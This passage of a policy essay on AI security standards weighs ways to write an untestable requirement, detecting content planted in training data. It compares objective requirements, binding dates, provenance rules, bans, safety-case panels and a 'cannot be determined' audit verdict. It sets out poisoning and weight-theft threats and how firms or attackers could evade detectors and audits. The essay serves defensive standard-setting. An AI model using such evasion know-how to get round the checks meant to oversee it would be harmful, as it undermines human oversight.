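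The two views are partly about different problems. Someone trying to steal a model's weights or jailbreak it will study the certificate and look for whatever the tests left out. Flight-control software rarely faces such an opponent. Baker's history is therefore probably the better guide to theft and misuse, while the aviation record is more relevant to accidents. Even there, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves accept that aviation's methods seldom work for behaviour a system has learned.

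AI-written proofs weaken one part of the comparison with the Orange Book, because they remove much of the cost that made formal verification unattractive. If Baker is right about politics, that will help less than engineers might hope. Cheaper proofs would have saved Digital some money on its security kernel, but the State Department would still have restricted the kernel's export, and banks would still have had no use for military labels.

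## How can a standard include an immature requirement without inviting box-ticking?

When nobody can test a requirement yet, the safest approach is usually to split it. The standard requires whatever an auditor can check today, gives a named body the money and a deadline to develop the missing test, and doesn't count the untestable part towards passing until that test exists.

A standard might include the clause "the developer shall detect adversarial content in training data", meaning material an attacker has planted to corrupt the model. If the clause is simply binding, an auditor can do little except confirm that a detector is running. A firm acting in bad faith could pass by installing a keyword filter and documenting it at length.

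### Eight versions of one clause

The wording and numbers in this table are invented.

| Version of the clause | What an auditor looks at | What a firm acting in bad faith produces | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out: no clause | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Guidance: developers should consider screening training data | At most, a policy document | A sentence saying that it considered screening | Nothing |
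| Objective requirement: developers may claim a detector now, and a later edition will require one | The detector, if the firm claims one | No claim, and lobbying to keep the clause optional | Failing the draft test, but only for firms that claim a detector |
| Binding from a date: from January 2029, the detector must catch 95 percent of a test body's secret set of attacks | The score | A detector tuned to leaked samples | A score below 95 percent |
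| Funded research: the developer spends 1 percent of its training budget on detection research and publishes the results | Accounts and publications | Ordinary engineering relabelled as research | Too little spending, or unpublished results |
| Cruder control: every training file must come from a listed source, with a stored copy and a record of its origin | A random sample of files, traced to their sources | A source list that covers most of the web | A file with no record or from an unlisted source |
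| Ban: no outside data in training until the detector passes a recognised test | Training records | Outside data relabelled as the firm's own | Any outside data in the training set |
| Safety case: the developer must convince an independent panel that planted content is unlikely to cause serious harm | The argument, its evidence and the results of the panel's own attacks | A polished argument that omits the bad results | A gap in the argument that the developer cannot close |

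Leaving the clause out takes little effort and misleads nobody, so it was a reasonable choice for class A2. But it usually leads to neglect, because a vendor that builds a good detector gets no credit for it. Guidance, such as the Orange Book's page on what lay beyond A1, at least states the goal. But nobody has to act on it, and some buyers will treat it as binding anyway, as one customer did by requiring an A2 product in a contract after the class had disappeared.

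### Objective requirements for phones

An objective requirement is guidance with a promise to make it binding later. NIAP's *Protection Profile for Mobile Device Fundamentals* (2014), which covers phones and tablets used at work, has an annex of security features "not yet widely-available in commercial technology". A phone could be certified without these features, but a vendor that already had one could claim it and have the laboratory check it. The vendor then got credit for the feature, which LOCK's developers never did. Apple, BlackBerry, Microsoft, Motorola and Samsung helped write the profile, so the main vendors knew which features were due to become mandatory.

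Most of these features came with a test. One rule, for example, required a phone to be able to send all its internet traffic through an encrypted connection to the employer. The evaluator records the traffic before and after switching the connection on, and checks that nothing travels outside it. As with automatic braking, the control was still rare, but a test for it already existed. An exception was the isolation of the processor that runs the phone's radios from the main processor's memory, camera and microphone, where the evaluator would mainly check the vendor's own description of the design.

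NIAP kept its promises unevenly. The version of February 2014 recommended four objective requirements for ordinary company-owned phones, and told readers to expect them to become mandatory in the next revision:

- a log of security events;
- encryption of sensitive data whenever the phone is locked, and not just when it is off;
- isolation of the radio processor;
- a warning banner for users.

When NIAP issued the next version that September, all four were still optional. NIAP had made two other features mandatory, including the rule on encrypted traffic. Products entering evaluation after the third quarter of 2015 would also need the log, the encryption and several other features.

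The revision history in NIAP's *Mobile Device Fundamentals* (2022) lists ten objective requirements that became binding: two in 2014, six in version 3.0 and two in 2022. Five of the six in version 3.0 had carried the 2015 deadline. The banner had no deadline and became binding only in 2022, more than eight years after it first appeared in the annex, although displaying a message on a screen is easy. The ten do not include isolation of the radio processor, and a rule about saving the state of the random number generator when the phone switches off was still not binding.

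Ten is a modest number, since the annex had about twenty items in February 2014 and later versions added more. The history may omit some changes, though. The deadlines seem to have helped, but NIAP probably set them for features it already expected vendors to have ready, so some of the requirements would have become binding soon even without deadlines. NIAP's *Mobile Device Fundamentals* (2025) still tells readers to expect such requirements to become mandatory, but "in a future revision" rather than the next one.

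Adversarial content is a harder case because there is also no test for detectors. An objective requirement for a detector would need two deadlines, one for publishing the test and a later one for passing it.

### Deadlines and triggers

A binding date works best when the control is immature but a test for it exists, as with the exhaust limits. Without a test, the date can arrive with no way to enforce the requirement. The court in the air bag case addressed this by starting the compliance period only once the agency had published a proper specification for the test dummy. But that solution alone lets everyone wait. NIST's list of approved tests for side-channel leaks appears to have been empty for years, and no deadline obliged anyone to fill it.

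The clause therefore also has to specify what happens if the test is late. For example, it might require the standards body to choose publicly between extending the deadline, tightening the cruder control and banning some uses of outside data. Somebody would have to sign any extension and give reasons for it.

Reviewers should also check whether the requirement does any good. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, co-organised workshops in 2022 on how other industries developed standards. It recommended regular checks on whether AI standards work, and NIST-supported testbeds for monitoring those standards. It also wanted the US Defense Department to set thresholds or triggers for stricter testing of military AI.

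A trigger can follow the risk more closely than a date can. A standard could, for example, require the detector once a developer lets a model write or review its own security software. Thiergart and colleagues especially worry about this use because planted content could corrupt the model's security work. An auditor can probably check work records to see whether a model does this job, which is easier than judging how capable the model is. A firm could still avoid the trigger by calling the model's work "advisory", so the clause would have to define the job by what the model can access.

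### Paying for research, or forbidding the activity

An honest firm can fulfil a duty to fund research, even though it can't promise a breakthrough. Such a duty typically fails when auditors check the spending because they can't judge the science. Publishing the research helps if the firm includes failed attempts and lets outsiders attack the detector, though some attack samples will be too dangerous to release to everyone.

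It also matters who controls the money, because a firm has little reason to pay for research that exposes its own weak detector. A shared fund run by the test body avoids much of this conflict. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for the upper levels of their audit scale, with philanthropists, governments and AI companies jointly funding a portfolio of research and pilots. The seL4 proof, which was publicly funded, is also evidence for this approach.

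A ban reverses the burden of proof, because the firm has to wait until someone can show that the activity is safe. As a small example, the SL5 draft prohibits interactive programming inside the enclosures that hold a model's weights, and allows code to run there only after the developer has tested and signed it. The rule is easy to audit and gives developers a strong reason to improve their testing. Developers can tolerate it because their programmers can experiment elsewhere on the network.

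A ban on outside training data would be much harder to sustain. Developers build general-purpose models largely from text that other people wrote, so a regulator would face immediate pressure to grant exemptions, and with enough of them the ban would soon look like optional guidance. A narrower ban might survive, such as one on adding new outside data in the last stage of training a model that will work on the developer's own security.

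### Why a cap is easier to audit than a detector

A cruder control achieves only part of the goal, but it can be tested. For example, the hard cap on data leaving the SL5 enclosures applies to every bit that crosses the link, regardless of its meaning or sender. A tester can check the cap without knowing the thief's methods, and a small measurement error hardly matters.

A detector has to classify data by what it means and what it will do to a model. To test it, someone needs examples of planted content with a correct answer for each, and the most important examples are the ones the attacker has kept secret. Small errors also matter much more. If a detector misses one attack in a thousand, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 39 percent chance of getting at least one through. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is that low, a tester would need to run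 about 3,000 attacks without a miss, and those attacks would have to be representative of what the real attacker will try. A detector that passes may also fail a month later because someone has invented a new attack, whereas an unmodified link doesn't get faster.

The cap is simple, but it protects model weights only because they are so large, and it does little to protect smaller files. A link of one megabit per second carries about 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is enough for a great deal of source code and research notes. Even for the weights, a thief who could compress a terabyte to a quarter of its size would need 23 days to send it out instead of 93.

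Nothing so simple exists for incoming data, because even a short planted document may do harm. The nearest equivalent is a rule that every training file must have a listed source and a record of its origin. An auditor can draw 500 files at random and trace each one. If 1 percent of all files have no record, the auditor has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The same arithmetic that favored the attacker over the detector favors the auditor here, at least if the firm has handed over a complete list of its files.

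Once somebody discovers that an attacker has planted content on a listed site, records of origin let the developer find everything that came from that site, though they don't prevent the attack. The drafter also has to limit what the source list can include, or a firm will meet the requirement by listing "the public internet".

### Asking experts to judge

When a goal can't be reduced to something an auditor can measure, the developer can use a safety case to combine several kinds of evidence, such as the source records, the detector's known weaknesses and the results of attempts to corrupt the model. The safety case can also change as methods improve, as in British defence contracts after 2004. OpenAI's safety cases rely partly on monitoring models' written reasoning, but its own researchers expect this monitoring to become harder, so a panel would have to ask what would replace it.

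Panels typically fail by judging how well a safety case is written. The developer chooses which evidence to include, so the panel can't tell from the document whether bad results were left out. A panel needs its own budget for attacks, access to the raw test results, and a list of findings that would lead to rejection, agreed before the developer submits anything. It should also record the developer's main predictions so that someone can later check how often accepted safety cases were wrong. Strigini's complaint about expensive but mistaken dependability claims suggests that the error rate might be high.

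Developers can also capture the experts. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a safety case, and many of them have worked for a developer or would like to. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, choose their own criteria rather than accept the company's, and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. These rules would address the more obvious conflicts of interest but would do little about a panel whose members share the developers' assumptions because they all trained in the same few places. That is a reason to reserve expert judgement for requirements where a cruder control would miss most of the danger.

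### Labels for controls and tests

A buyer who reads that a company "meets the standard" can't tell which requirements anyone was able to check. The standard can help by printing two labels next to each requirement, one for the maturity of the control and one for the maturity of the test. Some of the SL5 requirements might look like this:

| Requirement | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Ordinary engineering | Repeatable measurement |
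| Chips that keep their memory from a compromised host computer | Research prototypes | Repeatable for known attacks |
| Vetting that keeps spies out | In use, with unknown success | None for the result; auditors can check only the procedure |
| Detection of adversarial content | No known design | None |

Research funders can use the labels to see where the gaps are. The labels also stop readers from trusting a weak test just because a strong one appears on the next line.

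Labeling a requirement "immature" invites delay. A developer that doesn't want to pay for a control has an incentive to call it immature, and often knows more about the technology than the people assigning the label. American carmakers were in the same position when California waited for a satisfactory device to appear on the market. The standards body should therefore assign the labels itself, and each label should lapse after a year unless the body publishes reasons for renewing it. Outsiders should be able to submit a working test at any time. CSET's proposed NIST portal, which would collect technical developments relevant to standards, would help here. Still, even an easy requirement with no technical obstacle can stay on a waiting list for years, as NIAP's warning banner did.

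### "Cannot be determined"

If auditors may only pass or fail a requirement, they have to guess when no test for it exists, and an auditor who depends on the client for future work will mostly guess in the client's favour. A third answer, "cannot be determined", removes the need to guess. Financial auditors can already do something similar by declining to give an opinion on a company's accounts if they could not obtain enough evidence.

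An auditor who answers "cannot be determined" should explain why. If no adequate test exists, the firm has done nothing wrong and should face no penalty. If a test exists but the firm withheld the data or refused access, the result should count as a failure, because otherwise every firm with something to hide would aim for this answer. In both cases, the auditor should also record what evidence would settle the question.

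Requirements that cannot yet be tested should stay out of the pass mark. Suppose a standard has 40 requirements, six of which have no usable test, and a firm meets the other 34. Scoring the firm 40 out of 40 would credit it with six things that nobody checked, while scoring it 34 out of 40 would penalise it because no usable test exists and give it a reason to produce paperwork for the other six. A more accurate certificate would record that the firm met all 34 testable requirements and list the remaining six by name as "cannot be determined".

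Although those six don't count towards the pass mark, a regulator deciding whether a company may release a model can still look at the list and refuse. An unanswered question about planted content may matter more than 34 passes on door locks and network cables. The regulator would be openly making a judgement about risk, rather than asking an auditor to disguise it as a measurement.

Auditors could start giving the new answer routinely, because it offends nobody and takes less work than a difficult investigation. Publishing how often each auditor uses it for each requirement would help. If most auditors reach a verdict on the chip requirement and one almost never does, the oversight body can send a second team to repeat some of that auditor's work.

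That remedy fails if every auditor often gives the answer and is right to. Customers and legislators would then see certificates full of open questions, and some would demand a plain yes or no. A standards body that gave in would return to the original clause, with an auditor confirming that a detector is running.
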